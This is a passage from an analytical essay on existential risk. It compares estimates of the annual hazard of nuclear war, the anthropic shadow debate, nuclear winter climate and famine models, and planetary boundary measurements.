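That is about one incident every three years, each with roughly one chance in ninety of ending in nuclear war. The median survival time is ln 2/h, or 184 years, by which point half of all civilisations with this hazard would have had a nuclear war. The optimistic and pessimistic cases change both a and p. The last column applies each hazard to the whole period since 1945.

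| Case | Share of incidents known (a) | Chance of escalation (p) | Hazard per year | Median survival | Chance of 81 years without war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 years | 91% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 years | 74% |
| Pessimistic | 0.33 | 3% | 1.55% | 45 years | 28% |

Alfano also drew a and p at random from ranges around these values. In the moderate scenario, p mostly fell between 0.1% and 12%. The median survival time was 161 years, with a 90% interval from 11 to 2,181 years. The median is shorter than 184 years because low values of a raise the hazard more than high values lower it.

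Alfano acknowledges that the assumptions drive the result, and calls the exercise a scenario analysis in which the hazards are calculated directly from assumed escalation probabilities. Those probabilities are based partly on history. Senior officials in the Cuban crisis put the chance of war between a third and a half, while most analysts think a technical false alarm is much less likely to end in war. The details of an incident can shift this judgement. Alfano writes that retaliation was under active preparation in both 1979 and 1983, but in Baum and colleagues' account of the 1983 incident, Petrov kept his alarm to himself, so nobody had begun to prepare.

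The calculation leaves out the fact that no nuclear war has happened in eight decades, and including it changes little. If the three cases start out equally likely, the optimistic one becomes 47% likely, the moderate one 38% and the pessimistic one 15%. Earth's history is still compatible with a hazard that would end half of all civilisations within 45 years.

A longer list of close calls doesn't improve the estimate much by itself either. Suppose we apply Laplace's rule to incidents instead of years. Alfano's eight incidents in 70 years, none of which led to war, give the next one a 10% chance of leading to war, so the hazard is about 1.1% a year. Baum and colleagues list 59 incidents in 73 years besides the 1945 bombings. The chance per incident is then only 1.6%, and the hazard is about 1.3% a year. A longer list means more incidents per year but a lower estimated chance of war from each,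 and the two effects nearly cancel. Close calls add information only when someone can judge from the details how near each came to war, and historians disagree about that.

The formula also treats incidents as independent, with the same p for each. As Alfano notes, the Cuban crisis contained several near-escalations but counts as one incident, and the alarms of 1979 and 1983 all occurred during one four-year stretch of high tension. Alfano suggests a model in which each incident temporarily makes others more likely, but eight incidents are too few to fit such a model.

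### A war is not yet a filter

Alfano is concerned with detectability loss, and the headline figures are based on the assumption that every nuclear exchange causes it. If only half of exchanges did, the median survival time would roughly double. If one in a hundred did, it would be a hundred times longer, about 16,000 years in the moderate simulation. Alfano thinks the assumption is defensible for severe wars, but admits that the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence on the hazard of war.

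A civilization could fall silent after a nuclear war without going extinct or collapsing beyond recovery. How often a war would cause either of those two outcomes depends on how it affects harvests and whether survivors can rebuild.

Alfano calculates that reducing L, the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation, from a million years to 161 would cut the expected number of detectable civilisations by a factor of 6,211. But 161 years is a median. If the spread in the moderate scenario reflects real differences between civilisations, the long-lived ones raise the average time to war to about 810 years, and the number falls by a factor of about 1,200. The reduction would be much smaller still if even a few civilisations learned to remove the danger altogether, as Shklovskii and Sagan expected.

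The estimates also apply only to civilisations in a situation like Earth's during the Cold War, with rival powers, forces ready to launch on warning, unreliable early sensors and a few people deciding whether to launch. Alfano accepts that a planet with one government might avoid these conditions, and that another species might develop quite different weapons.

### Breaking the path to war into steps

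Other analysts have tried to estimate the chance of each step on the way to war. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, did this in 2008 for a crisis like the one over Cuba. Four things have to happen: an initiating event, its growth into a major crisis, the use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. From three events in about fifty years Hellman put the first at 6% a year, and gave the second a chance of one in three. No history exists for the last two steps, so he allowed each anything from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the low values gives

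0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002,

or 0.02% a year, and the high values give 0.5%. Hellman considered this a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. He compared it to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

Baum and colleagues like the method but think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well. Three initiating events are a small sample, and with slightly different luck there might have been one or five. Hellman's chance of war per crisis, 1% to 25%, also looks much higher than Alfano's 1.1% per incident, partly because Hellman counts only major crises, while Alfano's incidents include false alarms that officers dismissed within minutes.

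Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches nuclear weapons in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a disaster. In the United States, an alarm first prompts a conference of warning staff. If it still looks serious, a second conference assesses the threat, and then a third briefs the president. War follows only if the alarm passes every stage and the president orders a launch. The 1979 alarm got no further than the second conference.

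The fault tree separates crises from calm periods, because leaders are more likely to believe a warning when they already expect an attack. It also includes the possibility that a government blames its rival for a terrorist's nuclear bomb. Barrett and colleagues estimated a median probability of about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. According to a summary by the IEET, a think tank, the risk remained significant even with fewer false alarms than in the Cold War, and even if such a war could begin only in times of high tension.

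In 2013 Carl Lundgren combined judgements about crises with data on false alarms to estimate the odds of nuclear war over several decades. According to Alfano, the results varied by orders of magnitude depending on the assumptions. Alfano also warns against comparing yearly averages with the chance of war during a crisis, which can be far higher. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. If so, that month was at least 75 times as dangerous as an average one.

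Baum and colleagues tried to list every route to nuclear war and found 14 scenarios. In six, a state knowingly strikes first because of a war or crisis, and in the other eight it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already begun. Only three of the 14 involve deliberate escalation, which the threat of retaliation should be best at deterring, and the other eleven all involve some mistake. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate the probability of any scenario because the estimates would need considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong.

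| Estimate | Routes to war it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | All | About 1.2% |
| Hellman | A crisis like the one over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | A false alarm in the United States or Russia | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Alfano | Any that began with a catalogued kind of incident | 0.1% to 2% |
| Baum and colleagues | 14 scenarios | No estimate |

The overlap between the estimates supports them less than it seems to, because they draw on the same few incidents and Alfano chose the range for p partly to agree with earlier models. Hellman, and Barrett and colleagues, each left out routes to nuclear war that the others included, so the total risk could be higher than either found. The overlap does make some extreme views hard to defend. With a hazard of 10% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be only about 1 in 3,000. A hazard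 of one in a million a year would mean that almost none of the close calls came near to causing a nuclear war.

### The anthropic shadow

Nobody could look back on a war that had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this biases the historical record. They were thinking mainly of natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. Suppose that in some period a catastrophe has a chance P of happening, and that humans would survive it with a chance Q. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is

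PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors would then see catastrophes 5.5 times less often than they happen. This factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should put no confidence in historical estimates of disasters that would certainly kill everyone. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a related point about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005).

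The same idea applies to nuclear weapons. Lacki worries that we would remember a lucky escape from the Cold War even if civilisation had ended in nearly every other history. Alfano also draws on this idea, and thinks the record of close calls probably makes the danger look smaller than it is.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth threatened by a supervolcano. Jack's geological record shows k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal. If each generation faces an eruption with chance P, and life survives each eruption with chance Q, the probability of that record is proportional to

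P^k (1 − P)^(n − k) Q^k.

The last factor is the same for every P, so it cannot favour one value over another. The rest is the formula for the probability of k heads in n coin flips, so Jack should conclude that P is close to k/n, as he would for the coin's chance of heads.

Ćirković and colleagues were right that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But Jack also knows that life has lasted for n generations, which would be unlikely if eruptions were common. Taking this into account lowers his estimate of the rate and exactly offsets the first effect. Thomas therefore calls the anthropic shadow a case of base-rate neglect, the error of judging evidence while ignoring how probable the hypothesis was beforehand.

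Thomas then imagines Jill, who reads the same geological record from Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't harm her. She could observe an eruption that was fatal on Earth, so she can treat the record as ordinary evidence. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth. He differs only in being Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes, so he can treat the record the same way. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case by splitting the evidence in two and showing that the shadow argument ignores one part.

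Thomas concedes that the conclusion depends on a disputed choice. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances once they know who they are. Someone who starts out not knowing which person they are, and then reasons about how many observers each history contains, can reach a different answer. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions concern this kind of reasoning, and people who side with Grace or with her critics may also disagree about it.

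The dispute matters less for nuclear war because the anthropic shadow applies only to events that leave no observers, and most nuclear wars would leave some. If P is 50% and Q is 90%, Ćirković and colleagues' formula gives an understatement of about 6%. If Petrov had reported the alarm and a war had followed, historians would probably still have survived to record it. Even for a war that left nobody, Thomas's argument means that our survival is ordinary evidence of a lower hazard. That evidence is weak, given the 91%, 74% and 28% chances of 81 years without a nuclear war, but the hazard estimate needs no upward correction.

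### A hazard that changes

All these calculations become less certain when the hazard changes over time. Alfano assumed that it fell after 1991 to about 29% of its earlier level on average. In the moderate case, this gives a hazard of about 0.11% a year and a median survival time of roughly 650 years. The evidence for the assumed drop is one incident in 29 years, compared with seven in the previous 41. But this difference depends on the catalogue's rules for counting incidents. Baum and colleagues list President Trump's August 2017 threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea, which looks like an explicit threat by a leader in a crisis. They also list false missile warnings in 1960 and 1980 that seem to meet Alfano's rules for the Cold War years.

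Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had reversed the decline. He wrote that the world had in effect been playing a round of nuclear Russian roulette every fifteen years before the invasion, and every year since. With a six-chambered gun, that raises the yearly risk from about 1% to 17%. The war's first three years passed without a nuclear attack, but there was a 58% chance of that even at 17% a year.

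By late 2026 several of the conditions behind the lower hazard had weakened. With New START gone, no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) points to Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, part of the force Russia would use in a nuclear war. Some nuclear-armed states have also widened the circumstances in which they would consider using nuclear weapons. AI adds a newer uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting where experts described uses ranging from early warning to advice for the president. They thought using AI to support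 decisions could bring extreme risks, though it might also improve the analysis of intelligence. One panellist added that slow decisions can help calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. Nobody has a sound way to convert these changes into a new yearly probability.

Suppose a civilisation needs 300 years between its first nuclear weapon and self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. If Alfano's optimistic, moderate and pessimistic hazards stayed constant, about 71%, 32% and 1% of such civilisations would get there without a nuclear war. Even if every war permanently ended a civilisation's chances, a 1% success rate would explain only a small part of the filter. If the dangerous period lasted a thousand years, about one civilisation in five million would avoid war at the pessimistic hazard, but one in 43 still would at the moderate one. Over ten thousand years, virtually none would avoid war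 even at the moderate hazard. Nuclear war could therefore be most of the Great Filter only if civilisations stayed exposed for thousands of years without learning to reduce the risk, and if hardly any recovered from their wars.

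## Climate and crop models of a nuclear war

Whether a civilisation recovers from a nuclear war depends first on how many of its people survive. Blast, fire and fallout kill people in and around the targets. Estimates that reach billions of deaths depend on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities spreads through the upper atmosphere and blocks so much sunlight that harvests fail for years. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so these estimates rely on a chain of computer models, and an error in an early model carries through to the estimated death toll.

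### From the explosion to the soot

The heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the shock wave starts more by breaking open buildings, pipes and fuel tanks. At Hiroshima the separate fires merged into a firestorm, a single mass fire whose rising hot air pulls in wind from all sides. The firestorm burned about 13 square kilometres, died down some six hours after the explosion, and may have released a thousand times as much energy as the bomb.

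Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India*, used that fire as their template. They calculated that a 15-kilotonne bomb, the size of Hiroshima's, could kill about 700,000 people if it exploded in the air over the most crowded part of Pakistan's cities. A 100-kilotonne bomb could kill about two million. Fallout is worst when bombs explode on the ground, because the fireball draws up soil, and radioactive particles stick to it and fall within days, while they are still very dangerous. They assumed explosions in the air and left fallout out of their totals, but warned that it could kill more people than they had counted.

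They estimated the soot from the number of people in the burned area. Each person accounts for about 11 tonnes of flammable material, such as furniture, asphalt roofs, plastics and fuel. About 2% of what burns becomes soot, and rain removes a fifth of the soot on its way up, so

soot = people × 11 tonnes × 0.02 × 0.8.

In a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre, roughly the density of the part of Hamburg that burned in a wartime firestorm, a 15-kilotonne bomb would burn an area with 260,000 people and 2.9 million tonnes of fuel. About 46,000 tonnes of soot would reach the upper air. A hundred such fires would send up 4.6 million tonnes.

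Sunlight heats dark soot, and the warmed air carries it higher. Within weeks it can rise into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where no rain washes it out. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose this way in 2017, climbing from 12 kilometres to more than 23 in about two months. This confirmed that smoke can lift itself, but the fires put only about 6,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, so they are much weaker evidence of how much a burning city would add.

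### A colder, darker and drier planet

Richard Turco and colleagues coined the term "nuclear winter" in 1983. Models from that decade, including theirs, covered only the lower atmosphere or simulated only a few months, so they could not show how high the smoke would rise or how long it would last. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated ten years with a NASA model that included a full ocean and the atmosphere up to 80 kilometres.

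One climate simulation put 150 million tonnes of smoke above the United States and Russia during one week in May. The simulated world cooled by 7 to 8 °C for several years, compared with about 5 °C at the depth of the last ice age, and was still 4 °C colder after a decade. Summers cooled by more than 20 °C over much of North America and by more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia. In Ukraine, daily minimum temperatures stayed below freezing for over two years. Rain and snow decreased by 45%, because a colder surface evaporates less water and because the summer monsoons, which need land warmer than the sea, collapsed. The smoke took 4.6 years to fall to 37% of its starting mass, compared with about one year for particles from a large volcanic eruption. A run with 50 million tonnes produced roughly half the cooling for about as long.

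The same group modelled a smaller war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007), in which two subtropical countries each dropped 50 Hiroshima-size bombs on the other's cities. The bombs carried less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. With five million tonnes of soot, the model nevertheless gave 1.25 °C of cooling and about 10% less rain. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 brought killing frosts to New England in the summer of 1816 and famine to Europe, but its effects lasted only about a year.

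Toon and colleagues then imagined a war between India and Pakistan in 2025, when they expected each country to have up to 250 warheads. A terrorist attack kills much of India's government, Indian tanks cross the border, and Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons against them on its own soil. Within a week, 150 larger weapons have exploded over Indian cities and 100 over Pakistani ones. Between 50 and 125 million people die at once, depending on whether the weapons yield 15 or 100 kilotonnes.

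| Study | Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Global cooling | Loss of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock, Oman and colleagues | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 5 | 1.25 °C | 10% |
| Toon and colleagues | 250 of 15 to 100 kilotonnes | 16–37 | 2–5 °C | 15–30% |
| Robock, Oman and Stenchikov | Most of the world's arsenal | 150 | 7–8 °C | 45% |

The largest case is extreme today. In later studies, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotonnes, all exploding over cities, produce 150 million tonnes of soot or more. That is more warheads than all nine nuclear states combined now have deployed, so they would have to bring more out of storage during the war. They would also have to aim nearly every warhead at places full of flammable material.

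### Failed harvests and famine

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues published the best-known famine estimate in Nature Food in 2022. They fed the temperature, rain and sunlight from six simulated wars into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the ocean changes into a model of fisheries. They then calculated the calories available in the second year, assuming that people eat all stored food in the first year and that countries stop trading food.

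Cold stunts crops and delays their ripening, so some do not mature before the season ends. In simulations with five million tonnes of soot, harvests fell by 7% for five years, more than the largest drop since global records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes they fell by up to half, and with 150 million tonnes by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing could not make up the difference, since wild sea fish provide less than 1% of the world's calories.

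| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
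| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that each country keeps as many people as possible alive on 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. It also assumes that people eat half of the grain that now goes to animals. The figures are out of a population of 6.7 billion, because Xia and colleagues used food data from 2010.

In the smaller wars, much of the famine comes from the end of trade. In the five-million-tonne case, the world would have about 13% more calories for people than in 2010, because they would be eating grain meant for animals, but the 255 million would still starve because the food would be in other countries. Even with normal harvests, a complete stop to trade would leave about 5% of people, some 350 million, without enough food. In the 47-million-tonne case, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the grain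 grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. In the 150-million-tonne case, there would not be enough, because global calories would fall by more than 70% even with no household waste.

Distance from the war would offer little protection, because the soot would spread around the world. A region's food supply would depend more on how much cooling its crops could tolerate. In the largest war, China, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99% of their calories and India about two-thirds. Australia would do best because its spring wheat, which would supply nearly half the country's calories, would grow about as well as now or better in the cooler weather. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. These figures exclude the destruction in the countries at war, so a bombed country would have less food than estimated.

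### How much soot would rise

The climate effects of a nuclear war depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and researchers disagree about that far more than about how the climate would respond to it. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war of 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, simulating the fireball, the spread of the fire, the smoke plume and then the climate. The fires put about four million tonnes of carbon into the air, according to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), but the carbon did not stay there. The cooling was small, brief and mostly near the Arctic.

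*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the amount of soot entering the climate models and the kind of fire that follows a bomb. Toon and colleagues object that the Los Alamos result came from one simulated fire about eight kilometres from the centre of Atlanta. The area had only 1.07 grams of fuel per square centimetre, about a tenth as much as the least crowded city target in their own war scenario. According to a standard American handbook on nuclear weapons, firestorms need at least four grams. Toon's method gives 0.87 grams for the Atlanta site, so the two teams nearly agree about the fuel there but disagree about whether the site can represent Karachi or Mumbai.

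The Los Alamos team replied in 2019 that their critics' assumptions were too pessimistic. Some of those assumptions do lean that way. Toon and colleagues assume that everything inside a firestorm burns, which they call an upper limit, and they make no allowance for fuel buried under collapsed buildings, which might be a fifth of the total or more.

Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, tested the point directly in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual fire plumes for the same 100-bomb war and passed the soot to a global climate model. ZME Science reports that fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, close to the figure Robock's group found, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. The result supports each side for a different kind of target, so the central question is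 how densely fuel is packed in the areas that burn.

This makes it misleading to average the two results, as a commenter on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* warns. If firestorms form, they lift soot high, and if they don't, most of it washes out, so an average describes a fire that neither team expects. The Los Alamos study also doesn't establish what a war between the United States and Russia would do, because it covered only 15-kilotonne bombs. On Toon's assumptions, a 100-kilotonne bomb would burn an area nearly seven times as large.

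Small errors also multiply. If half as many weapons hit cities as Toon's method assumes, each burned half as much fuel, half as much of that fuel turned to soot and half as much of the soot rose, the 150 million tonnes of soot would shrink to about nine. The number of people without food in Xia's table would then drop from more than five billion to well under one billion. Equal errors in the other direction are less plausible, since the largest scenario already assumes that nearly all the fuel burns.

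In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to the United Nations, Jehn (2026) of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) finds weaknesses on both sides of the debate. The Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Most of the studies that predict severe cooling come from a small circle of researchers and share the same few simulations, so the number of studies adds less confidence than it seems to.

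### Two official reviews

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021, traces the effects from detonation to society and finds that uncertainty accumulates at each step. The uncertainty is greatest for fires and their smoke, and for how people would behave afterwards. Researchers know little about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns or how much soot rain removes from a plume.

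The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It criticised some earlier work for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely, and it wanted a realistic mix of urban and other targets. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, its members urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes instead of focusing on extremes. Their main recommendation was that several teams run different models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do for global warming. The committee estimated no deaths and had no mandate to study fallout. It also ran no models itself, so its report neither confirms nor refutes nuclear winter.

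The United Nations set up its own panel in December 2024. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel will study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, including the radiation that the American review left out. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* notes that the last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988. The 21 members met in Geneva in September 2026 and will report their findings in 2027. One of them, the physician Masao Tomonaga, told reporters he hoped science would show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Existing climate and crop models do not support that claim.

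### What would lower the toll

Xia and colleagues left out most of the steps people might take to feed themselves. The world stores enough food for about three-quarters of a year, so strict rationing would make some of it last into the second year. Most plants would be outside their usual climate in a nuclear winter, but farmers could replace failed rice and maize with cold-tolerant crops and grow maize closer to the equator.

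The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have promoted the more radical option of food that needs little or no sunlight. Candidates include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* describes a search for toxins in another possible food, a concentrate made from red maple leaves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* presents balanced diets of such foods for a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere.

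Jehn concludes that neither physics nor technology would prevent people from growing enough food, and cites a 2024 study in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, and perhaps all, of the famine deaths. That study and Xia's use similar climates and differ mainly in how they assume people respond. Jehn's group works on emergency foods, so it has an interest in their success, but it acknowledges the obstacles. The war would damage factories, ports and power grids. By one estimate, losing fertiliser and pesticides would cut harvests by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. Governments might also hoard food, as several did on a much smaller scale during the rice crisis of 2007–2008. Nobody has yet grown crops in a field under the light and temperature of a nuclear winter, though trials in growth chambers have begun.

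Islands in the Southern Hemisphere would have the best chance without such cooperation, because the ocean keeps them milder and a war in the north would probably spare their cities. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for mixes of hardy crops that could feed New Zealand, on the harsh assumptions that all trade ends, even with Australia, and that nobody eats the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export. Shortages of imported fuel and medicine may be harder problems for the country than food production. Without diesel, it may be unable to harvest or move even a plentiful wheat crop. Refugees would also come from hungrier countries. Alfano cites recent work on such island refuges as a reason to study what happens after a war as well as whether it starts.

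### Could a war kill everyone?

A nuclear war could cause extinction directly only if it reached people everywhere. The review *Extinction of the human species* judges this unlikely. In Xia's largest war scenario, blast and fire kill 360 million people, about 5% of the world population, and all the targets are in seven northern countries. Heavy fallout would land mostly near and downwind of the targets.

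Soot also heats the stratosphere, which speeds up reactions that destroy the ozone shielding the surface from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of five and 150 million tonnes of soot, and estimates that the extra ultraviolet light after a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of deaths, far fewer than the famine. The extra light seems to harm crops substantially only in the most severe wars.

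Hunger is the most plausible way for a war to kill most people, but the models fairly clearly indicate that some would survive. In Xia's worst case, food remains for about 1.4 billion people in the second year, roughly the world's population in the 1870s. Harvests fall further in the third and fourth years, which the famine count does not cover, but there would be far fewer people to feed. Even 1% of the food people had in 2010 would keep about 100 million alive on 1,911 calories a day, if it reached them. To starve everyone, the cold would have to ruin farming, fishing and foraging in every region at once.

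The worst soot event that scientists have simulated suggests that a nuclear war would fall far short of causing human extinction. After an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago, burning forests may have put about 15,000 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, a hundred times as much as in the largest simulated nuclear war. The impact and its aftermath killed all dinosaurs except birds, along with many other species, but small mammals survived without stored food, tools or fire.

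Slower effects are harder to rule out. Most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years. The National Academies committee raised the possibility that growing ice and snow could reflect enough sunlight to start long-lasting ice-age conditions. Jehn cites one study that projects a mass extinction of other species. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and shortages of irrigation water, all of which would make the famine worse.

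None of the models includes fighting among survivors. Xia and colleagues assume that each country divides its food in the way that keeps the most people alive, which hungry people and their governments might well refuse to do. They could eat the seed grain, kill the breeding animals or go to war over the places that still had harvests. Speakers at a workshop described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) also expected supply chains to fail one after another far from the fighting. Such failures could kill many more people than the climate models project, and leave the survivors without the machines and skills that kept the old population fed. The failures would be less likely to kill the last few million people, who would be scattered across several continents and many islands and would need much less food.

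## Measurements of damage to the biosphere

Damage to the biosphere is already happening, so scientists can measure it directly. Thermometers, satellites and species counts show fairly well how far the planet has moved from the conditions in which people built farms and cities. These measurements are much less useful for estimating how many people could live in the new conditions, so researchers rely on models and argument for that, as they do for nuclear winter.

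### The nine planetary boundaries

The best-known summary of the damage is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. It covers nine processes that help keep the planet stable and sets a limit for each. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now publishes a yearly update. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) uses the Holocene, the stable period of roughly the last 12,000 years in which people took up farming, as its baseline. Scientists track each process through one or two quantities, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The limit marks the edge of a "safe operating space". Past the limit, risk increases until it reaches a high-risk zone, where severe and irreversible damage becomes a strong possibility.

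Setting a limit takes judgement, as with ocean acidification. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells from a mineral called aragonite. Scientists track the aragonite saturation state, which falls as shell-building gets harder, and they set the limit at 80% of its pre-industrial value. In 2025 the limit was 2.86 and the ocean stood at 2.84, so PIK declared the boundary crossed. But nobody expects an abrupt change at exactly 80%. PIK had also raised the limit from 2.75 that year, after revising its estimate of the pre-industrial ocean, and the ocean would still have counted as safe under the old limit.

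The number of planetary boundaries crossed rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to The Daily Star's *How healthy is our planet?*, and reached seven in 2025. Some of the rise comes from better measurement, because Rockström's team had no figures for two of the nine processes in 2009. PIK's 2026 assessment, published in September, again found seven boundaries crossed, all of them getting worse (Sangomla 2026, *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*). Climate, the loss of living nature, fertiliser pollution and synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone, while land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk.

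The table gives one indicator for each process. The 2026 readings come from Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion site to PIK's reports.

| Process | Indicator | Limit | High-risk line | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 426 |
| Loss of living nature | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 | 100 |
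| Land use | Share of original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| Fresh water | Share of land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Fertiliser pollution | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 165 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Synthetic substances | Share released without adequate safety tests | 0% | None set | Above limit | Above limit |
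| Airborne particles | Difference between hemispheres in haze | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
| Ozone loss | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 286 | 286 |

Carbon dioxide is still below its high-risk line, but climate change counts as high-risk because of a second indicator, the extra heat that human emissions trap. That is 3.1 watts per square metre, about twice its high-risk line. The apparent recovery of forests from 59% to 64% in one year is too fast to be regrowth, so revised data or methods must explain most of it. A change that large shows that some of the measurements are rough.

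Critics often object that most of the boundaries are not global tipping points, where a small change triggers a large and often irreversible shift. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes had no planetary threshold of their own. Fertiliser runoff, for example, can suffocate the fish in a gulf, but nobody has found a global nitrogen level at which the planet changes state. Supporters reply that the limits are precautionary and that regional damage adds up, weakening the planet's ability to absorb shocks. PIK itself defines boundaries and tipping points separately, and IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn*, which covers an earlier edition, notes that a breach does not mean drastic change overnight.

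Some thresholds are regional, and a global average can miss them. Earth Commission's *Safe boundaries* describes a January 2026 finding that air pollution over South Asia raises the risk of severe drought once it passes a certain level. The global indicator for airborne particles, however, is well within its limit.

Crossing seven planetary boundaries therefore does not mean that civilisation faces seven threats to its survival. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and the world's population has since grown from about five billion to more than eight billion. This growth is only weak reassurance about the future, because some of the harm takes decades to arrive, but it does mean that crossing the boundary did not cause an immediate collapse.

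### Warming so far and warming to come

Globaia's *How likely is the harm, if we do nothing?* (2026) reports that 2024 was 1.60 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, the first full year above 1.5 °C. August 2026 was the hottest month on record, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to aim for 1.5 °C. Those targets refer to averages over decades, so a single year above 1.5 °C does not settle whether they have been missed.

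Carbon dioxide's effect on temperature depends on ratios. Each doubling adds roughly the same warming, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is about

ΔT = S × log₂(C/280),

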